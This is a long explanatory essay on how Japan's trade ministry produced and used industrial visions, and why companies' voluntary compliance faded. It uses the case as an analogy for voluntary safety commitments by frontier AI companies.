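# When government and industry stop sharing a technology vision: Japan's record and voluntary coordination on AI safety

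## How Japan's trade ministry made and used industrial visions

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Japanese government and the country's large companies agreed about once a decade on which industries and technologies Japan should build next, and the agreement was published in a document called an industrial vision. By the 1990s these documents still appeared, but they no longer had much influence on what companies did, and scholars disagree about why. The answer matters outside Japan because governments now rely on a similar arrangement with frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what governments expect from these firms on safety rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government that no law enforces. Japan has several decades of experience with companies that went along with their government without being legally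 required to, and then stopped.

### The ministry and its instruments

The Japanese government created the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) in 1949 by merging its commerce ministry with its trade agency, and turned it into today's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in 2001. The 1952 law on MITI's duties covered foreign trade, manufacturing, mining, energy, patents, industrial standards and small business, but MITI had to share authority with other ministries. According to *Dynamics of Japan's Trade and Industrial Policy in the Post Rapid Growth*, the official history that METI commissioned from its own research institute, RIETI, MITI needed the Ministry of Finance for anything involving foreign exchange. The Ministry of Transport was responsible for shipbuilding, and it was never quite clear how MITI and the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications divided responsibility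 for information and communications.

MITI had two kinds of bureau. Vertical bureaus each looked after particular industries, such as chemicals or heavy machinery, and talked to the companies in them every day. Horizontal bureaus handled what all industries had in common, such as taxation, trade problems and technology. Wada's *The Role and Characteristics of Industrial Policy in Postwar Industrial Recovery* describes how the two kinds of bureau pooled their information and how the minister's secretariat combined it into policy. Wada worked at MITI for about 30 years from 1966, so his account is well informed and sympathetic to the ministry.

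Wada ranks the ministry's methods by how much force they had. Laws, some supportive and others regulatory, had the most. Next came administrative guidance, which consisted of requests, warnings and advice to companies and had no direct legal force. The vision was the mildest method, since it only told companies where the government thought industry should go.

A case from retailing shows how guidance could work and how it could fail. *Industrial Policy in Japan*, a 1991 paper by the University of Tokyo economist Okuno-Fujiwara, describes how local shopkeepers used informal hearings to delay new supermarkets for years after the builder had notified MITI. In 1979 MITI issued guidance that a store should open within 13 months of the notice. The shopkeepers then moved their bargaining to the period before the notice, which the 13-month limit did not cover.

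A deliberation council (*shingikai*) is a standing advisory body that discusses policy before a ministry adopts it. Japanese ministries had more than 200 of them, according to the publisher's summary of *Advice and Consent*, a book on the system, and their members included business people, officials, scholars, journalists and trade unionists. MITI's main council was the Industrial Structure Council, which grew out of a council on "rationalisation" that the ministry set up in 1949. According to SGI's *Consensus Building*, part of a project that compares how countries are governed, vested interests have traditionally had a strong influence on which academics sit on advisory bodies.

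A research consortium is a joint research project of rival companies that the government organises and partly pays for. MITI adapted the idea from Britain in 1961. Okuno-Fujiwara notes that Britain had one permanent association for each industry, while Japan's consortia each brought together from two to more than 50 firms to solve a particular technical problem and then dissolved.

### From draft to budget

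The ministry produced a vision roughly every ten years. Every year it also produced a "New Policy", the package of proposals behind its budget request. The vision came with no funding, so it could affect public spending only through the New Policy.

The vision for the 1970s shows the ten-year cycle best. In December 1969 MITI set up an internal study group under the director of the policy planning office in the minister's secretariat. Its four subcommittees covered the overall picture, international economic policy, domestic industry and public infrastructure. The group released a summary report on 4 August 1970. The Industrial Structure Council published its own interim report in May 1971, and this is what people usually mean by the 1970s vision.

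MITI consulted industry throughout the drafting, without waiting for the council to meet. Japan had thousands of industry associations, from Keidanren, the national business federation, down to local chambers of commerce. Wada explains that MITI usually drew up plans with their input and then had them pass the details on to their members. Associations sometimes did the background research too. When MITI was preparing its 1956 law to modernise the machinery industry, it commissioned the Japan Machinery Federation to study the industry's condition. Officials also met executives and academics in informal study groups after work. Trade press reporters interviewed people in government and industry daily, and each side read the resulting articles.

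It is hard to say whether government or industry led this process. Wada attributes the sectoral policies of the rapid-growth years more to collaboration than to strong government leadership. Analysts at UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, went further and suggested that private companies may often have played a major role in setting the policies.

The council's formal debate came late. RIETI describes the officials' report of August 1970 as an early version of the framework that the council presented more thoroughly nine months later. By that account, the council filled out a structure officials had already built. Its debate still had substance, since many of the same companies had been talking to the vertical bureaus all along, but the council's minutes would be the wrong place to look for the moment of agreement.

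The yearly cycle then turned general aims into requests for money. RIETI sets it out almost week by week:

1. In March and April junior officials from across the ministry met in the secretariat and wrote a first draft, which the departments answered with proposals of their own.
2. Each bureau held hearings on its proposals, usually followed by two rounds for the ministry as a whole. Officials settled early on the projects that would use government loans and left to the end those that needed ordinary tax revenue.
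3. By mid-July the ministry had chosen the centrepiece of the next year's policy.
4. In late July and early August it took the priorities to the ruling party's commerce and industry committee and to the Industrial Structure Council.
5. By the end of August the request was with the Ministry of Finance. The cabinet decided on the budget at the end of the year, and parliament debated it after that.

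The official historians write that the content of the request rarely changed after it left the trade ministry. The Industrial Structure Council therefore dealt with the policy when it issued the vision and again each summer, when it saw that year's priorities shortly before they went to the Ministry of Finance.

The vision process led mostly to low-interest loans, tax relief and research subsidies. *Industrial Policy in Japan*, by the economic historian Okazaki, traces all three to the early 1950s. The government funded the loans largely from postal savings and lent the money to companies through public banks such as the Japan Development Bank. Until the early 1960s, MITI also decided which firms got foreign currency for many imports, a far stronger tool than the others.

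### What the visions proposed

The vision for the 1960s, published in 1963, focused on heavy industry and chemicals. It used two tests to decide which industries deserved support. The first was income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for a product rises when incomes rise by one per cent. If incomes grow by 10 per cent and car purchases by 20 per cent, cars have an income elasticity of 2, and a country that makes cars will see its markets grow faster than the world economy. The second was how fast the industry's productivity was rising.

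Okuno-Fujiwara adds a third criterion, the number of related industries whose growth would create jobs, but suspects that all three may have been "simply cosmetic", because MITI tried to promote nearly every major industry, including steel, cars, ships, oil refining, aircraft and petrochemicals. He quotes another economist, Ryutaro Komiya, who thought the government promoted whichever industries most Japanese felt the country had to have. If Komiya is right, the economic reasoning in the 1963 document largely justified what the country already wanted.

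During that decade MITI still tried to direct companies as well as advise them. In 1962 it proposed a law that would have given it wide powers over selected industries, with committees of officials, executives and academics to steer investment. Businesses, especially banks, opposed it, and parliament never passed it. According to Okuno-Fujiwara, by the end of the 1960s officials had reluctantly given up on direct regulation and moved from "hard" measures to "soft" ones, of which the visions are his main example. So the visions carried more weight in the 1970s partly because the ministry had fewer other ways to get what it wanted.

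By 1970 growth had also produced pollution, overcrowded cities and emptying villages. The council's 1971 vision answered with a change of aim, from pursuing growth to making use of it. It kept the two tests of 1963 and added two more, one on crowding and the environment and one on the quality of work. Industries that passed were "knowledge-intensive", and the council put them in four groups:

- research-heavy industries, such as computers, aircraft, electric cars, industrial robots, integrated circuits and nuclear equipment
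- advanced assembly, such as telecommunications equipment, computer-controlled machine tools and pollution-control equipment
- fashion-related goods, among them luxury clothing, furniture and electronic musical instruments
- information industries, including software, data processing and consulting

The list is long enough that few growing companies would have struggled to find themselves on it.

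The council submitted the vision for the 1980s to the minister in March 1980. According to *Keynotes of the Japanese Economy and Trade Policy in the 1980s*, a chapter of the same official history, the vision's slogan was "Creative Knowledge Intensity", and the new industries it suggested included biotechnology, new materials, new energy and fifth-generation computers. Its goals, broader than in earlier decades, were to contribute to the world as an economic power, to overcome Japan's lack of natural resources, and to balance vitality with comfort in daily life. The council expected companies to meet these goals largely by their own efforts, with policy in a supporting role. It also judged that Japan had caught up with Europe and the United States and would have to create technologies instead of adopting them as before.

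A vision for the 1990s followed in July 1990. The visions have since lost their influence, but the format continues. METI still has an Industrial Structure Council, and in June 2025 one of the council's committees published a report on Japan's industrial structure in 2040, according to METI's *Committee on New Direction of Economic and Industrial Policies*.

### The 1970s vision, from text to measures

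The turn to knowledge-intensive industry had a difficult start. Three months after the council's report, President Nixon ended the convertibility of the dollar into gold, which forced up the yen, and between January 1973 and January 1974 the price of oil rose from $2.60 to $11 a barrel. MITI spent the middle of the decade on prices and energy. RIETI acknowledges that the upheaval made it hard to give the vision priority, but says that policy followed it throughout. Because RIETI's account is an official history, it may favor the ministry, so this conclusion is worth checking against what the ministry did.

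MITI first reorganised itself. In July 1973 it took ten divisions, including those for electronics, data processing, cars and aircraft, out of its heavy industries bureau and made them the core of a new Machinery and Information Industries Bureau. Two committees of the council then wrote more detailed plans in the vision's spirit, one for information and one for machinery in the years 1975 to 1984.

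Parliament passed the law that gave the vision its legal basis in March 1971, two months before the council reported. The law promoted electronics and machinery and was based on a separate council report from July 1970. Under it, MITI had approved improvement plans for 95 types of product by September 1975, and companies that took part could borrow at favourable rates from two public banks. When the law expired, a successor in July 1978 favoured machines that incorporated computers and covered software for the first time. Both laws continued a series of temporary statutes that began in 1956, so part of what appears to be the vision's effect was an existing programme renewed with new priorities.

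The loans give the best measure of how far those priorities moved. The percentages here are calculated from the totals that RIETI reports.

| Fiscal years | Loans to machinery | Loans to electronics | Share going to electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1977 | ¥48.9 billion | ¥16.6 billion | 25% |
| 1978–1984 | ¥13.4 billion | ¥81.7 billion | 86% |

In the first seven years almost half of all the money, ¥30.9 billion, went to makers of car parts, an industry that is not among the council's examples. Pollution and safety were among MITI's reasons for supporting parts makers, so it could defend some of this lending under the new environmental test. The lending resembled the vision only after 1978, when integrated circuits were the largest item. By then expensive energy had been pushing Japan away from heavy industry for some time, and it would have done so without the council's vision.

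The government supported computers sooner, because Japan was opening its computer market to imports between 1972 and 1976 and IBM dominated the industry. From 1972 it paid half the development costs of three pairs of Japanese manufacturers, and in 1976 MITI set up a research consortium for advanced chips. MITI gave a ¥7.5 billion software programme, which ran from 1976 to 1981, to a company owned by 17 software firms and 13 banks. In nuclear power, the share of equipment made in Japan rose from 35 per cent at the Tōkai plant to 94 per cent at Ikata.

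MITI had little success with electric cars. The council had listed them among the research-heavy industries, and MITI planned to spend ¥5.7 billion on a six-year project from 1971. RIETI attributes the poor result to the firms meant to do the research, which "were not strongly convinced of the need" to put people and money into it. Researchers eventually produced an experimental car that performed about as well as a petrol one, but it cost too much. In 1977 an advisory body to the ministry set a target of 200,000 electric vehicles in ordinary use by 1986. Japan fell far short, and in 1991 MITI announced that it would leave the basic direction to the private sector.

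This failure is more informative than the successes. Chipmakers had a strong commercial reason to catch up with IBM and might have invested heavily whatever the council wrote. Carmakers had no such reason to build electric cars, and a place on the official list, a subsidy and a target together did not give them one.

### Three things that "sharing a vision" can mean

A "shared vision" between Japan's government and companies can mean three different kinds of agreement, and the record includes cases where one existed without the others.

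The weakest kind of shared vision is a forecast that government and industry both accept, such as that demand for semiconductors will grow quickly. Economists have modeled how even this can change what companies do. Suppose a chipmaker will build a factory only if it expects computer makers to expand, and computer makers will expand only if they expect cheap chips. If each expects the other to hold back, neither invests. If each expects the other to go ahead, both invest and everyone is better off. In both cases, the expectations turn out to be correct. A forecast that all of them have read, and know that the others have read, can move an industry from the first outcome to the second without anyone giving an order. Okuno-Fujiwara, who worked on the theory behind this, reports that some observers believe the ministry's visions worked this way, but adds that nobody had seriously attempted a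 formal analysis of such soft measures.

A shared goal is stronger than a shared expectation, because two parties can expect the same future and want different things from it. Wada recalls that in the postwar decades officials and executives both wanted to rebuild Japanese industry and worked together to do it. Officials and carmakers did not share a goal for electric cars, or at least not strongly enough for the carmakers to spend their own money on it.

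Agreement on who does what is the hardest kind to reach. In 1961 MITI announced a plan to cut the number of Japanese carmakers to at most three, one each for mass-produced cars, specialty cars and minicars. No carmaker opposed a strong Japanese car industry, but the companies objected to a division of roles that would have forced most of them to close or merge. They resisted successfully, and Okuno-Fujiwara counted ten carmakers still in business three decades later.

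The same distinctions apply to AI. A government and a frontier AI company may both expect systems that outperform people at most work, and both may want to avoid a disaster, but they can still disagree strongly about who tests a model before release and who has the power to stop the release. A joint statement about the future is good evidence that they share a forecast, but weak evidence that they share goals or agree on who does what. To judge those, one has to look at what each side spends and gives up.

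### When a company goes along

A company can also do what a government asks without sharing its vision at all. A rough way to separate the reasons is to suppose that a company complies with a request when

c ≤ b + p × L

Here c is the company's cost of complying, b is its gain from cooperating (such as access to research or the benefit of rivals cooperating too), p is the chance of a penalty if it refuses, and L is the size of that penalty. The penalty can be a fine, or a loan or licence that the ministry quietly fails to grant. The last two terms together measure leverage, meaning what a government can give or withhold to make a company worse off if it refuses a request.

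Suppose a request would cost a company 10, cooperation is worth 5 to it, and it expects a 50% chance of a penalty of 12 if it refuses. The gain from cooperating plus the expected penalty is 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 11, which is more than 10, so the company complies. If the government loses some of its power and the penalty falls to 6, the sum drops to 8 and the company stops complying. The same happens if the penalty stays at 12 but the gain from cooperating falls to 2, perhaps because the company no longer needs what its rivals or the ministry can teach it. An outsider would see the company stop complying in both cases, although the government lost power only in the first.

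The company may also have had so little to lose from the request that it would have complied with no penalty and hardly any gain. Its compliance would then not show how it would respond to a request that hurt its interests.

This formula is a simplification, and crude in places. Companies do not know these numbers, and they can comply partly, late, or only on paper. The gain from cooperating often depends on whether competitors cooperate too, and a company that expects to deal with the same officials next year may value their goodwill more than anything it could gain or lose today. The formula also treats the request as fixed, but in Japan companies helped write it, so they had every chance to keep c low.

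Each of the main explanations for why the visions lost their force can be read as a claim about one of these terms. One is that MITI's leverage shrank when it lost the power to withhold foreign currency and licences. Other scholars hold that c was small all along, so companies had mostly been agreeing to do what they already intended. The third explanation is that b fell once Japan had caught up with the West, leaving its companies with less to gain from acting together.

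## First account: agreement lasted while the ministry had leverage

The best-known explanation of why companies listened to MITI comes from *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, by the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson (1982). His history stops in 1975, before the visions lost their force, but his argument is easy to extend to their decline. If companies followed the ministry because it controlled things they needed, they had less reason to follow it once that control was gone.

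### Johnson's argument

Johnson divides capitalist states by what their governments try to do. A regulatory state, such as the United States, sets the rules of competition but takes no position on which industries the country should have. A developmental state chooses those industries and uses its powers to build them. From about 1955, Japan pursued fast growth through a system Johnson calls "plan rational". He clearly distinguished it from Soviet planning because Japanese companies were private and competed with one another.

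Johnson, borrowing a Japanese commentator's term, called MITI the "pilot agency" of this system. It recruited top graduates of the best universities. Officials at MITI and the other economic ministries drafted nearly all the laws, and many moved to senior jobs in business when they retired in their early fifties. In Johnson's summary, "the politicians reign and the bureaucrats rule" (quoted in *Japanese Political Economy and Industrial Policy*, Yang's notes on Johnson's book).

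Johnson doubts the popular idea that Japanese companies and officials cooperated because of their culture. He points out that for almost half of the fifty years he studied they did not cooperate, and that when they did, the government had sometimes deliberately arranged it. He describes something closer to a trade, in which MITI seldom gave orders, but companies that responded to its signals got loans more easily, paid less tax and won approval for their foreign technology contracts. Companies could decline, and Johnson names Sony and Honda as firms that succeeded without strong government ties, though he adds that there were few others.

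Johnson also thought the system needed a goal that the whole country broadly accepted, and saw it drift when the dollar and oil shocks of 1971 and 1973 upset that consensus. The leverage account is therefore narrower than his book, because it takes up only his explanation of why an individual company would do as MITI asked.

### What MITI could give or withhold

Johnson regarded control of foreign currency as the decisive tool. Under a 1949 law, the government and the banks held all the foreign currency that came into Japan, and importers had to obtain it from them. *The Foreign Exchange Allocation Policy in Postwar Japan* (Okazaki and Korenaga, 1999) describes the procedure. Every six months (at first every three), a council of ministers decided how much the country would spend abroad, using MITI's draft for goods. The draft divided imports into two lists. For goods on the automatic list,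 importers applied to a bank, which approved purchases as long as money remained in a shared budget. Goods on the second list each had a separate limit, and importers had to apply to MITI. If an application met the criteria the ministry had announced for that product, it issued the certificate the company needed to import, which was valid for four months.

In the first half of 1954, only 13 per cent of the budget went to the automatic list. The certificates were also worth money because import limits kept Japanese prices above world prices. If a material costs ¥100 abroad and sells for ¥130 in Japan, a certificate for ¥1 billion of it is in effect a gift of up to ¥300 million. Industries lobbied over the limits for the same reason. Ahead of the budget for late 1956, the big cotton spinners asked MITI to reduce raw cotton imports to support the price of their own products, and MITI agreed.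 When they asked again for the first half of 1957, MITI judged that their margins were already rather high and raised the limit.

The second tool was approval of foreign technology. A company needed MITI's consent to license a foreign patent or form a joint venture, and Johnson describes how officials used this power to push down royalties and rewrite terms in Japan's favour. Genther (1990), in *A History of Japan's Government-Business Relationship*, gives an example from the car industry. Isuzu built Hillman cars under a contract with the British maker Rootes that was due to expire in 1962. Rootes proposed to let Isuzu continue without paying for the rights, because an extension with no payment might not need the government's approval. The plan came to nothing, but Rootes presumably took MITI's powers seriously, since it offered to give up income to avoid them.

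Loans gave MITI a less direct influence. Japanese companies financed only about 16 per cent of their business with their own capital in 1972, compared with 52 per cent for American companies, and borrowed most of the rest from banks. The banks in turn depended on the Bank of Japan, which Johnson considered an arm of the Ministry of Finance. Tax breaks mostly let a company write off the cost of approved machinery sooner and so pay tax later. MITI needed the Ministry of Finance for both the loans and the tax breaks.

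MITI could also tolerate cartels, meaning agreements between rivals to limit output or fix prices. In a slump, steelmakers wanted to cut production together so that prices would not collapse. Such an agreement could bring criminal charges under the antitrust law, but the companies believed they were safe if MITI endorsed it. This made the ministry useful to the companies it wanted to influence.

The economist Yoshiro Miwa and the lawyer Mark Ramseyer think that Johnson and most other Western scholars overrated this leverage. They report in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats* (2002) that more than a third of the Japan Development Bank's lending in the 1960s went to ocean shipping. The industry's fastest-growing company, Sanko Steamship, had announced in the mid-1950s that it would take no more government loans because they came with government controls. It raised its money privately,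 and its market value rose from ¥3.6 billion in 1964 to ¥514 billion in 1973. This is strong evidence that loans did not give the government control, at least over a company with other lenders. It is little evidence about control through currency or technology, which had no private substitute.

### When each tool went

| Tool | What a company could lose by refusing | When MITI lost it |
|---|---|---|
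| Currency allocation | Imported materials and machines | Mostly 1960–1963; the currency budget ended in 1964 |
| Technology and investment approvals | Foreign licences and partners | In stages from the late 1960s; the legal basis in 1980 |
| Tolerated cartels | Protection for joint output cuts | 1980, when a court convicted oil companies |
| Administrative guidance with a threat behind it | Permits, through delay or refusal | Court rulings from 1969; the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 |
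| Loans and tax breaks | Cheap finance | No single date; a 1998 law told METI to favour particular industries less |

Writers date the end of currency control to either the early 1960s or the law of 1979–80, but they are describing different events. Import allocation ended first. In June 1960, under pressure from abroad, the cabinet adopted a plan to free 80 per cent of imports within three years. Okazaki and Korenaga's figures show the automatic list growing from 38 per cent of the currency budget in the first half of 1960 to 75 per cent in 1963. Miwa and Ramseyer, measuring by import volume, put the unrestricted share in 1963 at 92 per cent. The government dropped the currency budget in 1964, though a few goods, including coal, stayed under quotas.

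The 1949 law remained in force, however, and so did the Foreign Capital Law of 1950, which governed technology contracts and foreign investment. Companies that only wanted to buy ore or machinery were mostly free of MITI's control by 1964, but those that wanted a foreign licence or partner still needed permission for several more years. Officials loosened these remaining controls in steps from the late 1960s. In December 1979 parliament rewrote the 1949 law to allow foreign transactions unless the government restricted them, reversing the earlier rule that banned them unless the government approved. It also repealed the 1950 law, and both changes took effect in December 1980. By then MITI had already given up most of its leverage.

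Cartels lost their protection in the courts. During the 1973 oil crisis, Japanese refiners cut output and fixed prices under MITI's supervision. Prosecutors charged them anyway, and in 1980 the Tokyo High Court convicted the companies, holding that MITI's advice did not bind them. The Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in 1984.

Ministries kept issuing administrative guidance after they lost the tools that had backed it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which parliament passed in 1993 and which took effect in October 1994, guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat a company worse for declining. They may not hint that they will use a licensing power when they have no authority or intention to use it. If the company asks for the guidance in writing, they normally have to provide it.

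The courts had already established much of what the Act required. Miwa and Ramseyer describe the mayor of Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, who refused to supply water to a developer because it would not donate to the local schools. A court convicted him in 1984, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1989. The Act's additions were mostly practical, since a company could now get a record of what an official had asked for and why. But the Act could not remove a company's worry about displeasing officials it would have to deal with again the following year.

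### Early refusals

If companies complied because of MITI's leverage, they should rarely have refused while that leverage was strong, but critics point to some well-known refusals in the 1960s.

The first was over the bill to promote specified industries, which MITI had proposed in 1962 and was still pressing for in 1963. The bill included the ministry's 1961 plan for the car industry. Genther's version of that plan is milder than Okuno-Fujiwara's, with two or three companies in each of the three groups instead of one, but in both versions the plan would have kept newcomers out. In December 1962 a committee that included the presidents of the main car companies endorsed MITI's general approach, but they balked early in 1963 when MITI asked them to put it into practice. Even Toyota and Nissan, which would have gained most, stayed neutral because they disliked the degree of government involvement.

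Honda, which made motorcycles and had no car on the market, openly opposed the plan. It rushed out its first car in October 1963, before testing it fully, because it feared the law would permanently keep it out of the car market. It then had to withdraw and redesign the car. Parliament never passed the bill.

This case is less damaging to Johnson's account than it first appears. In his reading, which Genther accepts as one motive among several, MITI officials wanted the bill because they were about to lose control of currency and needed something to replace it. Companies also expected MITI to lose that control. Their refusal to volunteer for new controls is different from defying the old ones. Naohiro Amaya, a senior MITI official, thought the bill's fatal flaw was that it spelled out what everyone had left unsaid.

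The Sumitomo Metal case is a cleaner test. In July 1965 Japan's six large steelmakers agreed to cut output to 90 per cent of its earlier level and asked MITI to back the agreement. Sumitomo agreed reluctantly. It had invested heavily and exported more than its rivals, so it wanted the limits to cover only steel for the home market. In November it pulled out. MITI ordered it to cut production and threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal, which steelmakers need for their furnaces. Sumitomo said it would sue.

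Most Western accounts, including Johnson's, say that MITI won. Miwa and Ramseyer concluded from newspapers of the time that Sumitomo did. They also calculated how serious MITI's threat to restrict the company's coal was. Sumitomo had two months' supply in reserve and wanted to produce about 10 per cent more than its quota. If MITI had given it exactly enough coal for the quota, the company would have used a tenth of a month's supply from the reserve each month, and the reserve would have lasted twenty months. To exhaust it within six months, MITI would have had to cut the coal allocation by a third, and even then Sumitomo could have imported pig iron, which was unrestricted. MITI in fact gave the company all the coal its quota required.

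In January 1966 the two sides settled. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota for the last three months of 1965 by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The settlement excused the exports and took only the remaining 33,000 tons off its next quota. In August Sumitomo announced that it would ignore any further limits, and MITI ended them within days.

Sumitomo got the main thing it wanted, but it accepted a penalty for its extra sales at home, so "MITI lost" is slightly too strong. In the compliance condition, p × L was small because MITI had given up control of nearly all imports by 1965, and the one it still controlled could not hurt Sumitomo quickly enough. The case undermines Johnson's view that the ministry was strong in 1965, but it fits rather well with the idea that companies comply when they stand to lose a lot by refusing.

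When Mitsubishi Heavy Industries announced a partnership with the American carmaker Chrysler in May 1969, MITI could still restrict foreign investment in the car industry. The ministry had been encouraging Japanese carmakers to merge, partly to keep foreign companies from buying the weaker ones. Mitsubishi and Chrysler planned a joint venture in which Chrysler would hold 35 per cent. In October 1969, according to Toyota's *Section 2. Motorization and Liberalization of Trade and Capital*, the cabinet decided to open the industry to foreign capital from October 1971. Toyota's *Overall Chronological Table* dates the actual opening to April 1971 and the signing of the Mitsubishi–Chrysler alliance to a month later.

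Mitsubishi got its foreign partner after a two-year wait. The cabinet also capped foreign ownership of new joint ventures at 50 per cent and reserved the right to examine stakes in existing carmakers one by one. Chrysler never took Mitsubishi over, and it held 21.8 per cent when it began selling its stake in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chrysler Sells Off Almost Half of Its Stake in Mitsubishi*. The government could still affect the timing and the terms, but it did not stop a large company from finding a partner outside Japan.

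### What Johnson's side can reply

Johnson replied that cases like these made headlines because they were unusual, and that revolts did not happen "often enough to be routine". This is fair, but cases of compliance are hard to interpret, since a company that did what MITI asked may have been planning to do it anyway.

The timing of the refusals is a better reply, because all three came after the government had started to free imports. If leverage mattered, resistance should have grown as leverage fell, which is roughly what happened. The harder test is the 1950s, when MITI allocated most of the foreign currency. *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) describes MITI's 1956 proposal that Japan build its own airliner. The aircraft makers agreed, although they really wanted military orders, which then made up most of their business. In 1959 the government set up a company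 to run the project and became its largest investor. Six manufacturers built the parts and charged for their costs plus a profit.

The manufacturers had no reason to keep costs down or to find out what airlines wanted. By the 1969 financial year the company's accumulated losses exceeded its capital by ¥8.6 billion, and it lost another ¥14.5 billion the next year. The manufacturers said they were only subcontractors and that the government should pay. So even when the government had plenty of leverage, it got the companies to take part but not to try very hard.

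The currency system also appears to have mattered a great deal to companies. *Assessing the Effects of Japanese Industrial Policy Change during the 1960s* (Kiyota and Okazaki, 2016) covers 227 manufacturing industries from 1960 to 1969 and finds that output and employment fell when the government removed the import limits. This shows that whole industries benefited from the system. To have leverage over a single company, though, MITI had to be able to take the benefit away if that company disobeyed, and the study does not show that it could.

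Miwa and Ramseyer have a strong point here. In cotton spinning, the usual example of selective punishment, the ministry allocated currency by the number of spindles each firm had registered, so officials had little discretion. Firms with unregistered spindles bought their cotton on a resale market and were producing nearly 15 per cent of the industry's output by 1961. Miwa and Ramseyer also found no case before mid-1965 in which MITI had even threatened to use its currency powers to enforce an unrelated request. They read this as a sign that the power hardly existed. Johnson's side could answer that MITI had no need to make threats if firms already believed it would use its powers, so the absence of recorded threats cannot settle which side is right.

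The biggest problem with the leverage account is timing. MITI lost its strongest tool by 1964 and much of the next one by the early 1970s. Yet its vision for the 1970s shaped policy more than the one before it, and companies were still taking part in its programmes in the 1980s. Loans, research money and tolerated cartels may have partly replaced the lost tools until the courts and the 1993 Act reduced MITI's leverage further. But these tools were weaker, and it is odd that a weaker ministry produced more influential visions unless companies also had some other reason to go along.

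### Does agreement return when leverage does?

Since about 2020 the government has again given METI large sums to spend on industry, which allows a partial test of this account. The law that prepared the 2001 reorganisation had instructed the new ministry to stop or reduce measures that promote particular industries, according to *Establishment of the Ministry on Economy, Trade and Industry (METI)*. *Economic Security and the Revival of Industrial Policy in Japan* (Armstrong and Urata, 2026) traces the change since then. Rivalry between the United States and China, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine convinced Japanese leaders that the country depended too much on foreign supplies, and Parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in 2022. METI now pays large subsidies for semiconductor plants and supports work on critical minerals and cleaner energy, and its policy framework covers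 eight areas.

The money has changed what some companies build and where. In 2022, the government agreed to contribute up to ¥476 billion to a chip factory in Kumamoto majority-owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had to commit to at least ten years of production. The contract covers one plant and does not require TSMC to share METI's view of the future. A subsidy gives the government influence over the project it pays for, but most of that influence ends once the money is paid, unless the government can demand it back. In 1954, by contrast, a company that needed foreign currency had to return to the ministry every few months, for nearly everything it wanted to import.

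Large Japanese companies also earn much more abroad than they did then, and can raise money in many places. Subsidies alone are unlikely to restore the old relationship, and so far there is no good evidence that they have. Armstrong and Urata are more concerned about the costs, including the strain on public finances and the risk that governments will try to outspend each other.

On this account, companies keep voluntary promises as long as refusing to comply would hurt them. Judging by the Japanese cases, the government must be able to penalize one company lawfully, without hurting the rest of the industry, and before that company finds another supplier or partner. A company that will keep needing something from the government is easier to hold to its word than one that has already been paid. A government that loses one of these tools should review the promises that are most burdensome to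 companies, because companies are likely to drop those first.

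## Second account: the agreement was mostly for show

MITI's vision for the 1970s had more influence than the one before it, although the ministry had by then lost control over most imports. Sceptics about Japanese industrial policy argue that companies went along with the visions because doing so required almost nothing they did not already want to do. The cost of complying, c in the compliance condition, was close to zero, so it hardly mattered what MITI could offer or threaten. On this view, little real agreement broke down in the 1990s because there had been little to begin with.

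*Divided Sun* (Callon 1995) makes the best-known version of the argument. It studies four high-technology projects between 1975 and 1993, drawing on interviews with about 100 Japanese researchers, managers and officials. The projects were research consortia, which by then were the core of MITI's technology strategy. Callon concluded that they were neither cooperative nor successful. MITI fought with other ministries and the companies, and the companies fought with one another. He argued that the cooperation was often "nothing but a public show", and that MITI's ability to combine cooperation with competition was already failing when Johnson published his admiring history in 1982.

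### The supercomputer consortium

Supercomputers are the fastest computers of their day, and in the 1980s engineers and scientists used them for jobs such as designing cars and forecasting the weather. In 1981 MITI began a project to build one that could do 10 billion calculations a second (10 gigaflops). According to the conference paper *Overview of scientific computing system*, the budget was ¥23 billion, then about $100 million, and the work was due to end in the 1989 financial year. Six electronics companies took part, and three of them, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, shared the job of assembling the final machine.

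MITI had a reasonable case for paying. Fransman's *The High-Speed Computing System for Scientific and Technological Uses Project*, a chapter of a 1990 book on Japan's computer projects, explains that existing ways of making computers faster were reaching their limits. The alternatives were new chip materials and machines with many processors working at once, but companies were investing too little in them because nobody knew which would succeed. The companies also worried about IBM.

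The trouble began when the companies had to work in the same place. *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), a review of Callon's book in MIT Technology Review, recounts that engineers from NEC and Hitachi arrived at a Fujitsu research site and learned that they could not ride the bus between the site and the railway station, because they might overhear Fujitsu's secrets. They also had to stay in their own rooms except to use the toilet.

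Callon's evidence about the machine is more serious than the bus anecdote. To build one computer from three companies' work, Fujitsu would have had to give NEC and Hitachi detailed, confidential information about one of its existing products. Callon writes that this was something "it ultimately could not bring itself to do".

Meanwhile, all three companies were competing with each other to sell supercomputers. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society, lists their announcements. Fujitsu and Hitachi each announced a machine in the summer of 1982, within about a year of the project's start, and NEC followed in April 1983. In a second round between 1987 and 1989, NEC, a member of the consortium, embarrassed the ministry by announcing a faster machine than the consortium's, the SX-3. *'Gigaflops battle' resumes* (1989), an Economist article in the New Zealand newspaper archive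 Papers Past, reports that the SX-3 linked four processors for a peak speed of 22 gigaflops. MITI was still hoping to have its 10-gigaflop machine, with hardware by Fujitsu, early in 1990.

NEC's figure was a theoretical maximum for a computer that would not reach customers until mid-1990, so the gap was probably smaller than it looked. But NEC had clearly put some of its best work outside the joint project.

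Fujitsu joined the consortium, for which c in the compliance condition was small, but declined to hand over product details, for which c would have been large. A company that can choose which parts of a request to honour can keep c near zero even when the full request is demanding.

### Little money and few penalties

If a company's real plans differed from the agreed vision, the government would have needed money or penalties to change them. In *What's All This About Japanese Technology Policy?* (1993), Saxonhouse, an economist at the University of Michigan, looked for the money and found very little. He calculated that the Japanese government financed less than 2 per cent of the research that private companies did. The equivalent American share was 28.4 per cent, or 22.3 per cent without defence research. In 1989 Japan's government spent at most 0.03 per cent of national output on research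 meant to promote industry, and nearly five times as much on alternative energy.

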